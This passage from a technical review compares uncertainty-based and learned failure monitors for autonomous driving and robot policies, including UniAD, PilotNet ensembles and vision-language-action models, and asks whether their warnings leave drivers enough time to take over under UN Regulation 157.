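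When dropout was switched on in UniAD's planning stage, variation in the end of the planned path distinguished colliding paths from the others no better than guessing (AUC 0.50). On the recorded drives of nuScenes, the AUC was 0.64. Deep ensembles did no better on nuScenes, where the same measure had an AUC of 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for another planner, VAD.

A much simpler check did far better in the simulator, with an AUC of 0.80. It looked for overlaps between the planned path and UniAD's predictions of where other road users would be. So in many cases, UniAD had predicted the other vehicle's position well enough to reveal the danger but still planned a path into it. Uncertainty can miss this kind of failure too, because the planner can consistently choose a bad path even when it has all the information it needs about the scene.

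The result does not rule out that uncertainty is useful before some crashes. Xiong and colleagues applied dropout to only one part of the planning stage and used four random passes, whereas the 2018 work used 128 passes through nearly the whole network. On the recorded drives, using ten passes raised the AUC slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. The ensemble members also shared perception components, so they could not disagree about what the cameras showed. Because the simulator had only 14 underlying scenes, the 95% interval for dropout is wide, from 0.41 to 0.63, and is compatible with a weak signal. Every run was also dangerous. If uncertainty rose as soon as the added vehicle came into view and stayed high, it would distinguish these runs from ordinary driving but would not distinguish colliding paths from safe ones within them.

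Depending on the planner, 11% to 21% of the collisions on recorded drives involved an object that the planner had not detected, which is the kind of misreading described above. Xiong and colleagues also trained a failure predictor on the planners' internal representations, and its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.89 even for these collisions. With false alarms held to 10%, however, it caught a smaller share of them than of collisions with detected objects. A planner's internal representations can apparently contain some sign of danger even when the planner misses the object, and a predictor trained on past failures can detect that sign.

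### Warning by type of failure

Liang and colleagues come closest to separating failures by cause, although they tested a failure predictor rather than an uncertainty estimate. They ran DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. They trained a linear model to use each policy's internal representations of other road users, its own motion and the map to predict whether a failure would happen within 2 seconds. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.87 on routes not used in training.

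They also trained versions of the score for particular types of failure. The table gives the share of failures preceded by an alarm and the average warning time, counting a missed failure as zero seconds. The thresholds allowed alarms in up to 5% of safe frames.

| Policy | Collision with a moving road user | Collision with a stationary object | Traffic violation or wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
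| DriveTransformer | 55%, 0.8 s | 68%, 1.2 s | 86%, 1.3 s |
| UniAD | 61%, 1.0 s | 75%, 1.2 s | 50%, 0.9 s |
| VAD | 61%, 1.2 s | 87%, 1.4 s | 86%, 1.7 s |

For all three policies, the score predicted fewer collisions with moving road users than with stationary objects, and with less warning. This fits the argument about sudden hazards, though a moving vehicle isn't necessarily a sudden hazard. The average warning times cannot exceed 2 seconds because the researchers ignored alarms raised earlier than that.

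One of their comparison monitors measures something related to uncertainty, which is how much the policy's plan and controls change from one moment to the next. An ensemble instead measures how much they differ between networks. The monitor's AUC was 0.72 for DriveTransformer, 0.75 for UniAD and 0.81 for VAD, so an unsteady plan tends to precede failure even in policies far larger than PilotNet. Disagreement between networks might too, but this result doesn't show that, because the networks in an ensemble can agree at every step while their shared plan changes between steps.

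Liang and colleagues also fixed each threshold on one set of routes and then applied it unchanged to new ones, which the 2018 study did not do. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the alarm warned of 69% to 72% of failures, with false alarms in 3% to 6% of safe frames. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it warned of 50% to 68% of failures.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could repeat this experiment with uncertainty estimates. They would run recent policies in closed loop, without automatic braking, and record how much the members of a full ensemble disagree when they differ in perception as well as planning. For comparison, they would also test dropout throughout the network, the linear failure predictor and the measure of unsteady plans.

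The experiment should deliberately produce all four kinds of failure. Researchers could create unfamiliar scenes by using weather and towns missing from the training data, and start a drift with small pushes to the steering. To produce confident misreadings, they could place ordinary objects in familiar streets and keep the runs in which the policy fails to detect them. For sudden hazards, they could have pedestrians step out at a known moment. About 100 failures of each kind would be enough to estimate the share preceded by a rise in uncertainty to within 10 percentage points.

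Each failure would need a safe counterpart, ideally the same policy driving through the same place without crashing. Drives through strange but harmless scenes would show whether the alarm responds to danger or only to novelty. The researchers would set the thresholds on separate routes, then count alarms in time windows of equal length before each crash and in the matching safe run. If uncertainty passed the threshold before 80% of drift failures but also in 75% of safe passes through the same bends, it would be detecting difficult bends rather than impending crashes.

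## Which uncertainty estimates predict failures best?

The 2018 simulator study found that mutual information was the best of several uncertainty measures, but it computed all of them from dropout. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues compared dropout, deep ensembles, SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures of a simulated car, and ensembles performed much better than the others. However, they apparently measured uncertainty in different networks from the ones that drove off the road, so the result may not show how well a network's uncertainty predicts its own failures.

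### The 2024 comparison

The car kept to its lane in the Udacity simulator at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h), and a failure meant leaving the track. Grewal and colleagues took the failures from three sets of simulated drives that earlier studies had recorded:

- Extreme weather: 21 laps in darkness, rain, snow or fog, or in a mixture of these.
- Moderate weather: 30 laps in milder rain, snow or fog, without large changes in brightness.
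- Faulty networks: laps in sunshine, driven by versions of PilotNet with deliberately introduced training faults.

To measure uncertainty, they trained new PilotNets on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving and kept only the networks that could drive several laps of every track without a mishap. For dropout, they tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes. For ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

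An alarm sounded if the highest uncertainty score in a window exceeded the threshold. The researchers looked for alarms 1, 2 and 3 seconds before each failure. They ranked the methods by F3, which is easiest to understand through the reciprocals of precision P and recall R:

$$\frac{1}{F_3}=\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{P}+\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{R}.$$

The score weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, so a system that predicts every failure scores 87 out of 100 even if 60% of its alarms are false.

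| Method | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 at 1 second | F3 at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76 | 81 | 69 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 96 | 80 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 89 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 69 | 62 |

The first three columns of figures are averages over all three sets of drives and all three times. The F3 values are averages of separate scores, so they differ a little from F3 scores calculated from the averaged precision and recall.

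Dropout, which uses driving networks to estimate uncertainty, did about as well overall as SelfOracle, an autoencoder that uses only the images. The difference was not statistically significant. The ensembles did much better than both.

Failures were harder to predict further in advance. The ensemble of 50 lost 16 points when predicting 3 seconds ahead instead of 1, and dropout lost 12. At 3 seconds, both ensembles predicted 84% of the failures, dropout 83% and ThirdEye 82%. The ensembles' advantage was in precision, which was 89% for 50 networks and 71% for five, compared with 34% for dropout and 24% for ThirdEye.

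The comparison somewhat favours the uncertainty methods, because Grewal and colleagues picked the best dropout and ensemble versions using the same failures they report results on. For SelfOracle and ThirdEye, they used the designs that had done best in the original studies. This advantage probably does not explain the ensembles' lead, since the ensembles performed well at every threshold.

Ensembles were also fast. On a desktop processor without a graphics card, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 networks took 17.7. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds, and dropout took 13.6 for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128. ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles because it computes an attention map for every image. A policy that issues 30 commands a second has 33 milliseconds for each, so both ensembles would finish in time, but dropout with 128 passes would not.

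### Why five networks beat 128 passes

A spread estimated from five outputs is much less exact than one estimated from 128. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n of them is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}},$$

which is 35% for five outputs, 13% for 32 and 6% for 128. The small ensemble nevertheless predicted failures far better, and raising the number of dropout passes from 32 to 128 lowered F3 slightly, from 76 to 74. Too few samples cannot have been dropout's main problem.

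A likelier explanation is that dropout varies a single set of trained weights. The best dropout version switched off 5% of the units on each pass, so every pass used most of the same network and would tend to respond to an unfamiliar image in the same way. Higher rates would vary the network more, but the car could not complete a lap at rates above 40%. The members of an ensemble train separately, so they can learn to steer by different features of the road, which agree in sunshine but may disagree in snow.

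The advantage of ensembles over dropout may depend on how much of the network is trained separately for each member. Xiong and colleagues tested an ensemble whose members shared their perception components, and it did no better than dropout. Grewal and colleagues instead trained every member all the way from the camera image to the steering command.

### The claim of no false alarms

According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks, but the detailed results do not support this for all conditions. The table gives precision and F3 for each set of drives, averaged over the three times.

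| Method | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22%, F3 71 | 26%, F3 67 | 63%, F3 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, F3 87 | 91%, F3 89 | 100%, F3 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, F3 100 | 91%, F3 90 | 98%, F3 93 |
| SelfOracle | 72%, F3 92 | 44%, F3 76 | 65%, F3 57 |
| ThirdEye | 19%, F3 66 | 12%, F3 47 | 43%, F3 84 |

In extreme weather, the five-network ensemble predicted every failure, but 58% of its alarms were false. An ensemble of ten did no better. Only the ensemble of 50 avoided false alarms in extreme weather, and its precision in moderate weather fell to 72% at 3 seconds before the failure. The claim holds for the five-network ensemble on the drives by faulty networks, and in moderate weather up to 2 seconds before the failure.

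SelfOracle beat the five-network ensemble in extreme weather, 92 to 87, although the paper concludes that ensembles outperform it under all conditions. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, which is good at recognising dark or snowy images. It did badly on the faulty networks, whose cars left the road in sunshine, where the images looked mostly normal.

The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of where its false alarms came from. One passage says the researchers counted them on sunny drives by a network without faults, and another says they measured precision in abnormal conditions. Dropout's low precision fits the second account better, because its threshold should have allowed alarms in only about 1% of sunny windows. The discrepancy matters most for the 50-network ensemble's perfect score. If the false alarms came from snowy drives, the ensemble could distinguish the dangerous parts of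 a snowy lap from the safe ones, but if they came from sunny drives, it might only have distinguished snow from sunshine.

F3 can also make a poor alarm look useful. An alarm that sounds in every window has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to b, the share of windows that precede a failure, so it scores

$$F_3=\frac{10b}{9b+1}.$$

If b were 25%, this permanent alarm would score 77, one point more than dropout's average. Grewal and colleagues do not report b, so readers cannot tell how much dropout and ThirdEye improved on a permanent alarm. The ensembles' scores of 90 and 94 are much harder to explain this way, because a permanent alarm would reach 90 only if nearly half of all windows preceded a failure.

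### Measuring one network while another drives

Grewal and colleagues used recorded drives from earlier studies but had to retrain PilotNet to measure its uncertainty. Their description implies that the retrained networks processed images recorded while other networks were steering. The abstract suggests otherwise, describing uncertainty computed "as the vehicle executes". The discussion of threats to validity covers the test scripts, the choice of simulator and the small number of driving systems, but not this mismatch between networks.

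The mismatch is small for the weather failures. The network that drove was an ordinary PilotNet trained on sunny images. The new networks are similar, so they would probably have struggled in the same snow.

The problem is serious for the faulty networks, because the uncertainty scores came from networks without the fault and so cannot have revealed it. A plausible explanation for the high recall is that the faulty network steered away from the middle of the lane, the camera then showed the road from an unusual position, and the fault-free networks disagreed about what to do. Grewal and colleagues take dropout's good results on these drives as evidence that it captures a model's internal uncertainty. But if this reading of their set-up is right, they did not measure the uncertainty of the model that failed.

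So the experiment supports a different use of ensembles, in which several sound networks monitor the input to another network that drives the car. They would respond to whatever makes steering difficult rather than to every change in the image. This could be practical, since it takes 2.5 milliseconds per image. The car could also compare the ensemble's steering with the driving network's and raise an alarm if the two differ.

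The results do not show that a policy's uncertainty predicts its own failures, and there is reason to expect worse results if the ensemble itself drives. Suppose the car follows the average steering angle of five networks, and the correct angle is zero. If one network is wrong by 10° and the others are right, the average is wrong by only 2°, and the standard deviation is 4°. If all five are wrong by 10° in the same direction, the average is wrong by 10° and the standard deviation is zero. Averaging removes many of the errors that disagreement would reveal, so the networks agree in a larger share of the remaining failures. Recordings of another network's failures underrepresent these cases.

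Michelmore and colleagues had already warned in 2019 against measuring a policy's uncertainty on drives controlled by another system. A fair test would let each ensemble drive until it failed and then examine its uncertainty in the seconds before the failure.

### The roundabout test

Michelmore and colleagues avoided the mismatch by having each network drive the car in their roundabout test in CARLA. They tested dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The car started about 10 metres from the entrance. The table gives the estimated probability that it took the exit without crossing preset safety boundaries, with a margin of error of 0.05 for each estimate.

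| Method | Probability of staying safe across all weathers |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
| Dropout | 0.58 (0.87 without rain) |

Dropout's probability would fall from 0.87 to 0.58 if a third of the runs took place in rain and the car failed in every one. Michelmore and colleagues expect that training in all weathers would restore the perfect record dropout had in clear weather. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came second, although it is the most faithful method in theory. The researchers attribute this to its wide variance, which sent more of its drives over the boundary. The network trained by variational inference failed mainly by veering into the centre lane.

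These figures measure how well the car drove under each method, not how well its uncertainty predicted failures. A network that always fails in rain could still have an excellent uncertainty estimate if its uncertainty rose sharply whenever it rained, while one that stays safe 91% of the time could show no rise in uncertainty before it fails in the other 9%. The results are a reason to prefer variational inference for steering through that roundabout, but not for deciding when to call a driver.

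### Why large policies need other estimates

PilotNet is about 4.7 megabytes, so even 50 copies fit on an ordinary computer. Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that learn from images and text before learning to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that dropout is of limited use if the model wasn't trained with it, and that large ensembles need a lot of storage and a lot of computation to train and run.

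Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) measured the computing time for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. A second copy needed about four hours of training on a graphics processor, and more each time new examples arrived. Scoring 500 situations with the best-known ensemble measure took 38.8 minutes, or almost 5 seconds each. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 65 metres while one situation was scored. Their code was not built for driving and could no doubt run faster, but five separately trained copies would need far more computation for a model like this than for PilotNet.

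Lee and Har instead create variants of one trained model by adding small random changes to some of its weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$ that takes $d$ inputs, variant k uses

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\!\top}.$$

The matrices A and B contain random numbers and have only 64 columns each, so the changes need little memory. The constant σ sets the size of the changes. The original model and four variants each output a movement, and the variance of these outputs is the uncertainty estimate. If the training data clearly determined the right movement, a small change in the weights should have little effect on the output.

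These models usually generate a movement from random noise, so a single model can produce several movements for the same scene. Sampling these movements is simpler than changing the weights, but it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as a choice between two good ways to grasp a cup. Lee and Har therefore give all five variants the same noise, so that only the weights differ.

Keller and colleagues use one unchanged model and measure how far its internal representation of a scene lies from those of its training examples. With z for the new representation, Z for the stored ones and k for a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 with distance, the score is

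$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,\big(K+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k(Z,z),$$

where K contains the similarities between the stored examples and λ is a small constant. The score is near 1 far from all training examples and near 0 close to one. It reduced the time per situation to about a tenth of a second. Like an input monitor, it contains no information about whether the policy's action is right, but it compares scenes in the terms the policy itself uses.

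### Results from robot arms

Researchers tested these estimates on robot arms that pick up and move objects, mostly in simulation. Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated attempts in which they moved the objects, changed the surroundings, or altered the objects' colours and sizes. They then gave a black cup to a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 600 simulated attempts, half of which failed.

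The table gives the AUC for telling failed attempts from successful ones. Action entropy measures the spread of movements sampled from one model. The novelty detector, RND, learns to imitate a fixed random network on normal data and makes larger errors on unfamiliar data. The failure classifier, SAFE, learns from the policy's internal activations in past successes and failures.

| Test | Changed weights | Action entropy | Novelty detector | Failure classifier |
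|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Har, simulation | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.736 | not tested |
| Lee and Har, real arm | 0.862 | 0.716 | 0.948 | not tested |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, familiar tasks | not tested | 0.793 | 0.874 | 0.930 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, new tasks | not tested | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.896 |

No method was best in every group of attempts. Changing the weights had the highest average AUC in simulation, but action entropy beat it in six of the twelve groups. Most of the difference in their averages came from a single group, in which action entropy did worse than guessing. Without that group, the averages are 0.886 for changing the weights and 0.880 for action entropy. Changing the weights beat plain sampling more convincingly, with a higher AUC than the variance of sampled movements in all twelve groups.

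On the real arm, the novelty detector predicted failures best. Lee and Har suggest that in a single, tightly controlled task, anything that looks new is also likely to cause failure. The test had only 20 failures and 30 successes, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.1.

Their method also needs tuning. The best σ was 0.6 for one model in simulation but 0.1 for the same type of model on the real arm, where a σ of 0.3 gave an AUC of 0.40. Lee and Har found the right value using 10 failed attempts with the familiar green cup, so this uncertainty estimate did require a few examples of failure.

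The failure classifier held up better on new tasks than the objections to such predictors suggest. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The classifier's score dropped little, while the novelty detector's fell from 0.874 to 0.661, presumably because it flagged everything in a new task as novel. However, the new tasks came from the same simulated benchmark, and the classifier had learned from the same policy's failed attempts, so the tasks differed less from its training data than an unforeseen road accident would.

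*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained classifiers predicted failures better than action uncertainty did. On one policy, three uncertainty monitors based on how the policy generates its movements had a balanced accuracy between 0.53 and 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The novelty detector and the two SAFE classifiers all reached about 0.87. None of the three uncertainty monitors compared separately trained networks, so the result is evidence against action uncertainty from a single policy but not against ensembles.

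These scores may overstate how well the monitors would predict failures on the road. Lee and Har, and Bhardwaj and colleagues, both rate each attempt by the highest score it reaches, so an alarm after the arm has dropped the cup can count as a success. Lee and Har show two examples in which the alarm came first, but their average detection time, 56% of the way through a failed attempt, does not show how often that happened. A late alarm can still help an arm, which can usually stop and try again, but not a car that has already left the road.

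### Unfamiliar tasks and failing attempts

Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar is easier than predicting which attempts will fail. Keller and colleagues tested the two separately by comparing uncertainty across ten tasks and then within each task. Across tasks, their uncertainty score had a rank correlation of up to 0.77 with the policy's failure rate, and a two-model ensemble reached 0.75. Counting the training examples for each task did at least as well, at 0.82.

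Within a task, where every attempt has the same number of examples, the scores predicted failures only slightly better than guessing. The best version of their score had an AUC of 0.61, and the ensemble had 0.55. This was partly because they measured uncertainty only at the start of each attempt, and 44% of the variation in outcomes came from chance differences between repeated attempts from an identical start, which no starting image could predict.

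When they introduced larger differences within a task, such as a blacked-out camera or a reworded instruction, the AUC rose to 0.79 for their score and 0.75 for the ensemble. Some changes still raised uncertainty without making the arm fail more often. For example, mild image noise raised the uncertainty measured by the part of the monitor that reads the wrist camera, but the arm succeeded as often as before.

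A driving monitor has the same problem on a snowy lap, where the driver needs to know which bend the car will miss. Only some of the PilotNet tests separate the two questions. Keller and colleagues state that they did not test handover to a person or warnings before a failure. In place of a human helper, they used a stronger policy that started the task from the beginning.

### A test on a current driving planner

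*Centaur* (2025) compares uncertainty estimates on Hydra-MDP, a driving planner that chooses among many candidate paths, using recorded scenes from NAVSIM. The best estimate was cluster entropy, which groups similar paths before measuring uncertainty. Hydra-MDP is much closer to current driving systems than PilotNet is, although it is not a vision-language-action model.

Grouping similar paths matters because a planner can spread its probability over paths that are practically the same. Suppose it gives equal probability to eight paths. Their entropy is 3 bits whether all eight pass an obstacle on the left or four pass on each side. After grouping by side, the entropy is zero if all pass on the left and 1 bit if they are split. Only the split indicates doubt about what the car should do, and that doubt could still be aleatoric.

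In *Centaur*'s test, cluster entropy identified 62.8% of the frames in which the planner failed, more than any other uncertainty measure. Ensembles identified 94% of failures on PilotNet, but the two tests define failure differently. *Centaur* also includes an example in which the planner failed despite a confident prediction, and the paper's uncertainty-based correction method could not fix it.

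In the same test, a cautious path also replaced the planner's path whenever uncertainty was high. This lowered the driving score with every uncertainty measure, and the measures that identified more failures lowered it more, because the replacement paths were so conservative.

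## Is the warning long enough for a person to take over?

Researchers who study uncertainty alarms tend to look about 3 seconds ahead. Michelmore and colleagues suggested in 2018 that this could be enough time to act, and 3 seconds was the longest interval Grewal and colleagues tested. Neither study included a human driver. Experiments with people suggest that 3 seconds can be enough for someone who is already watching the road, at least at town speeds, but that many people who have looked away would respond too late.

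### The time condition

An alarm leads to a successful takeover only if

$$t_{\text{warning}}>t_{\text{delay}}+t_{\text{takeover}}+t_{\text{manoeuvre}} .$$

The warning time here runs from when uncertainty passes the threshold until the crash, assuming the car keeps its speed. The delay is the time the car needs to turn the uncertainty into a sound, light or vibration. On the computer used in 2018, 128 dropout passes took about a sixth of a second. A monitor that averages its score over several images reacts more slowly. After the takeover time, the driver still needs time to brake or steer out of danger.

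How long braking takes depends on speed. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. At unchanged speed it would cover that distance in

$$t_{\text{manoeuvre}}=\frac{v}{2a},$$

so this is how long before the crash the driver has to start braking. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 m/s², which gives 0.5 seconds at 15 mph, 1 second at 30 mph and 2.2 seconds at 70 mph.

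Suppose a stationary obstacle is 3 seconds ahead when uncertainty passes the threshold. The alarm sounds 0.2 seconds later, and the driver brakes 2.1 seconds after that. The 2.1 seconds is the average response time in one simulator experiment when drivers were talking on the phone and the alarm combined a light with a sound.

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 s | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
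|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 20 m | 4.7 m | 3.2 m | Stops 1.5 m short |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40 m | 9.4 m | 12.8 m | Hits the obstacle at 16 mph |
| 70 mph (113 km/h) | 94 m | 21.9 m | 69.9 m | Hits the obstacle at 58 mph |

At 15 mph, the speed of the car simulated in 2018, the driver can take over in time. At 70 mph, a driver who responds just as fast starts braking after the car has covered 72 of the 94 metres available, and the remaining 22 metres are not enough to stop in.

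Steering can be quicker than braking at high speed. A sharp swerve with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² moves the car 2 metres in 1 second at any speed. In this example, the swerve would still come 0.3 seconds too late. But a car drifting slowly out of its lane may need only a slight correction. In the PilotNet comparison by Grewal and colleagues, every failure was a departure from the track. A three-second warning is more useful for those failures than for an obstacle in the road.

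The car can also gain time by slowing down before the person responds. If a car travelling at 30 mph would collide 3 seconds after its uncertainty passes the threshold, braking gently at 2 m/s² from that moment delays the collision to 4.5 seconds and reduces the impact speed to about 10 mph.

### How long takeovers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. It measures takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It cites a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the average was 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so no single takeover time applies to every situation.

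The table gives some of the comparisons they collected. All are averages from driving experiments.

| What changed | Drivers | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic to dense traffic | Young, no other task | 2.58 s to 3.52 s |
| No phone to phone conversation | Young, medium traffic | 3.32 s to 3.70 s |
| Light alone to light and sound | On the phone | 2.56 s to 2.11 s |
| Light alone to light and vibration | Watching a video | 2.42 s to 1.88 s |
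| Younger drivers to older drivers | Reading | 3.61 s to 4.33 s |

Dense traffic added almost a second, probably because the driver has more to check before acting. The phone conversation added less and did not slow older drivers in medium traffic, but people on the phone can still look at the road. The reading experiment had the longest times in the table, but its takeovers were not urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time. The age difference is also uncertain, since the experiment that varied traffic and phone use found none.

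Adding a sound or vibration to a light shortened drivers' response times by about half a second. This is useful when the whole warning lasts 3 seconds, but response times vary between drivers by more than half a second, with a standard deviation of about 1 second in most of these experiments. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, and the drivers who respond slowly are the most likely to crash.

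Drivers on the phone who got a light and a sound averaged 2.11 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.08 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for skewed quantities, one driver in 20 would need more than 4.1 seconds. In the obstacle example, a driver with the average time would stop in time at 15 mph, but about a third of these drivers would brake too late. About half would brake too late at 30 mph, and more than 99% at 70 mph.

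### How much time researchers recommend

People respond faster when they have less time. In one experiment at 60 km/h, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the car reached the limit of its abilities, and 2.98 seconds when they had 7. The overall average of 2.72 seconds may therefore overestimate how long drivers take after a 3-second warning. However, short warnings can make takeovers worse by causing drivers to brake or steer too hard.

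The experiments tabulated by Liang, Calvert and van Lint recommended warnings of between 5 and 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but one study found that drivers given 7 seconds still understood the situation poorly. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, which left 6 seconds of the recommended warning. Another experiment tested 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds of remaining time after takeover and found that drivers needed at least 4 to keep collisions below a set limit. Adding 4 seconds to the average takeover time gives about 6.7 seconds, more than twice the warning in the uncertainty studies.

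These recommendations partly reflect comfort and how well people drove after taking over. A warning shorter than 5 seconds can still help, because it may let a driver stop in time by braking violently. But it leaves little room for a slow response or a wrong first move.

A very long warning has drawbacks too. The review describes an inverted U, in which more time improves takeovers up to a point and then slowly makes them worse. If nothing seems wrong when the request comes, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right length also varies between people, and older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. A car can do this when it knows in advance that the driver will have to take over, such as at a motorway exit. An uncertainty alarm can't be timed this way, because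 the car can't request a takeover before uncertainty has risen.

### From hands on the wheel to stable steering

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint's definition of takeover time excludes the moment when the hands return to the wheel, because earlier studies found that people get their hands and feet into position about equally fast in easy and difficult situations, probably by reflex. Deciding what to do takes longer when the situation is complicated.

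*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) divides a driver's readiness into attention to the road, a grasp of the scene, the decision to step in and the ability to steer and brake safely. These develop at different rates, so the first movement of the wheel or pedal is an incomplete measure of readiness. For example, a driver might look up from a film, see a stopped van and steer left two seconds after the alarm. Most experiments would count this as a completed takeover, even if the driver hadn't noticed the car beside them and hit it.

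Published takeover times are too short for the time condition, because the condition requires the driver to have regained control and most experiments stop timing at the driver's first deliberate action. The difference matters more when the driver has to choose between lanes than when they only have to brake in a straight line on an empty road.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, study the first seconds after control passes to the person. They note that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are weak signs of a safe takeover. An earlier attempt to predict good or bad control during the first 3 seconds from physiological and other data reached an F1 score of only 64% (F1 weights precision and recall equally). Sun and colleagues model each driver's reaction delay, sensitivity to approaching objects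 and errors in judging distance, and update these estimates from what the driver does. In a study with 41 people, their model predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than models that did not adapt. A car with such a model could keep assisting after the takeover, when the driver has only just seen the situation.

### The driver who is already watching

A safety driver needs less time to take over because they have been watching the road and know roughly what is around the car. The review's closest figures for safety drivers come from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. The review does not identify the drivers, but most were probably employees testing the cars.

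If the driver takes over in 1.14 seconds and the delay is still 0.2 seconds, the total time including braking is 1.8 seconds at 15 mph, 2.3 at 30 mph and 3.6 at 70 mph. A 3-second warning is then long enough for braking at the two lower speeds. At 70 mph the driver would have to swerve, which takes about 2.3 seconds in total. For this kind of driver, the researchers' optimism in 2018 looks reasonable.

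The figures do not show that the alarm would help, because a watching driver may notice the mistake without it, especially if the car has started to drift or is heading for something visible. The alarm saves time only if it comes before the driver would have acted, so a test with safety drivers should compare takeovers with and without it. The benefit is probably greatest after hours of uneventful driving, when attention lapses.

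Owners of Level 2 cars fall somewhere between the safety driver and the person watching a film, because how closely they supervise the car varies from moment to moment. A designer who uses the manufacturers' 1.14 seconds for these drivers assumes that they are always paying attention.

### What the rules require when nobody responds

Regulators have had to decide how long a car should wait for a driver who may look away to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It allows the system to operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register.

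| Time since the takeover request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a light and add a sound or vibration; stop any film or game on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Make the request more insistent, including vibration if the car is moving |
| Until the driver responds or the stop begins | Keep driving, more slowly if necessary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin an automatic stop if the driver has not taken over |

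During the stop, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 163 metres during the 9 seconds of braking. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the car has to send the takeover request early enough to complete the stop before the event. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it has to send the request on detecting the event. After a severe failure of the car or the system, it may begin the stop at once.

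The car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. A collision with a stationary obstacle 3 seconds ahead at 70 mph meets this definition, because stopping within 94 metres takes about 5.2 m/s². A car that detects the obstacle at that distance must therefore brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. The more insistent request, due by 4 seconds, could come after the crash.

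A manufacturer has to declare which situations trigger a takeover request, and could presumably include high uncertainty among them. But the car would then have to keep driving safely for 10 seconds, using either the policy just flagged as unreliable or something else that can drive. An uncertainty alarm fits these rules best if it comes well before the policy fails, or if it triggers an immediate automatic fallback.

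The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. The car must detect at least two signs of this within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, the car may hand over control only if the driver also appears attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. These checks would catch someone asleep, but they rely on the hands and eyes, which Sun and colleagues describe as weak signs of a safe takeover.

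Later changes to the regulation have concerned other matters. *UN R157* (2025), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a supplement adopted in 2025 that mainly restricts where cars may change lanes. *UN R157* (2026), from the same site, describes a British proposal of May 2026 to revise some wording and require manufacturers to report critical incidents. Neither summary mentions a change to the 10-second minimum. In June 2026, the responsible UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). That regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185, is separate from R157.

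### When no alarm comes

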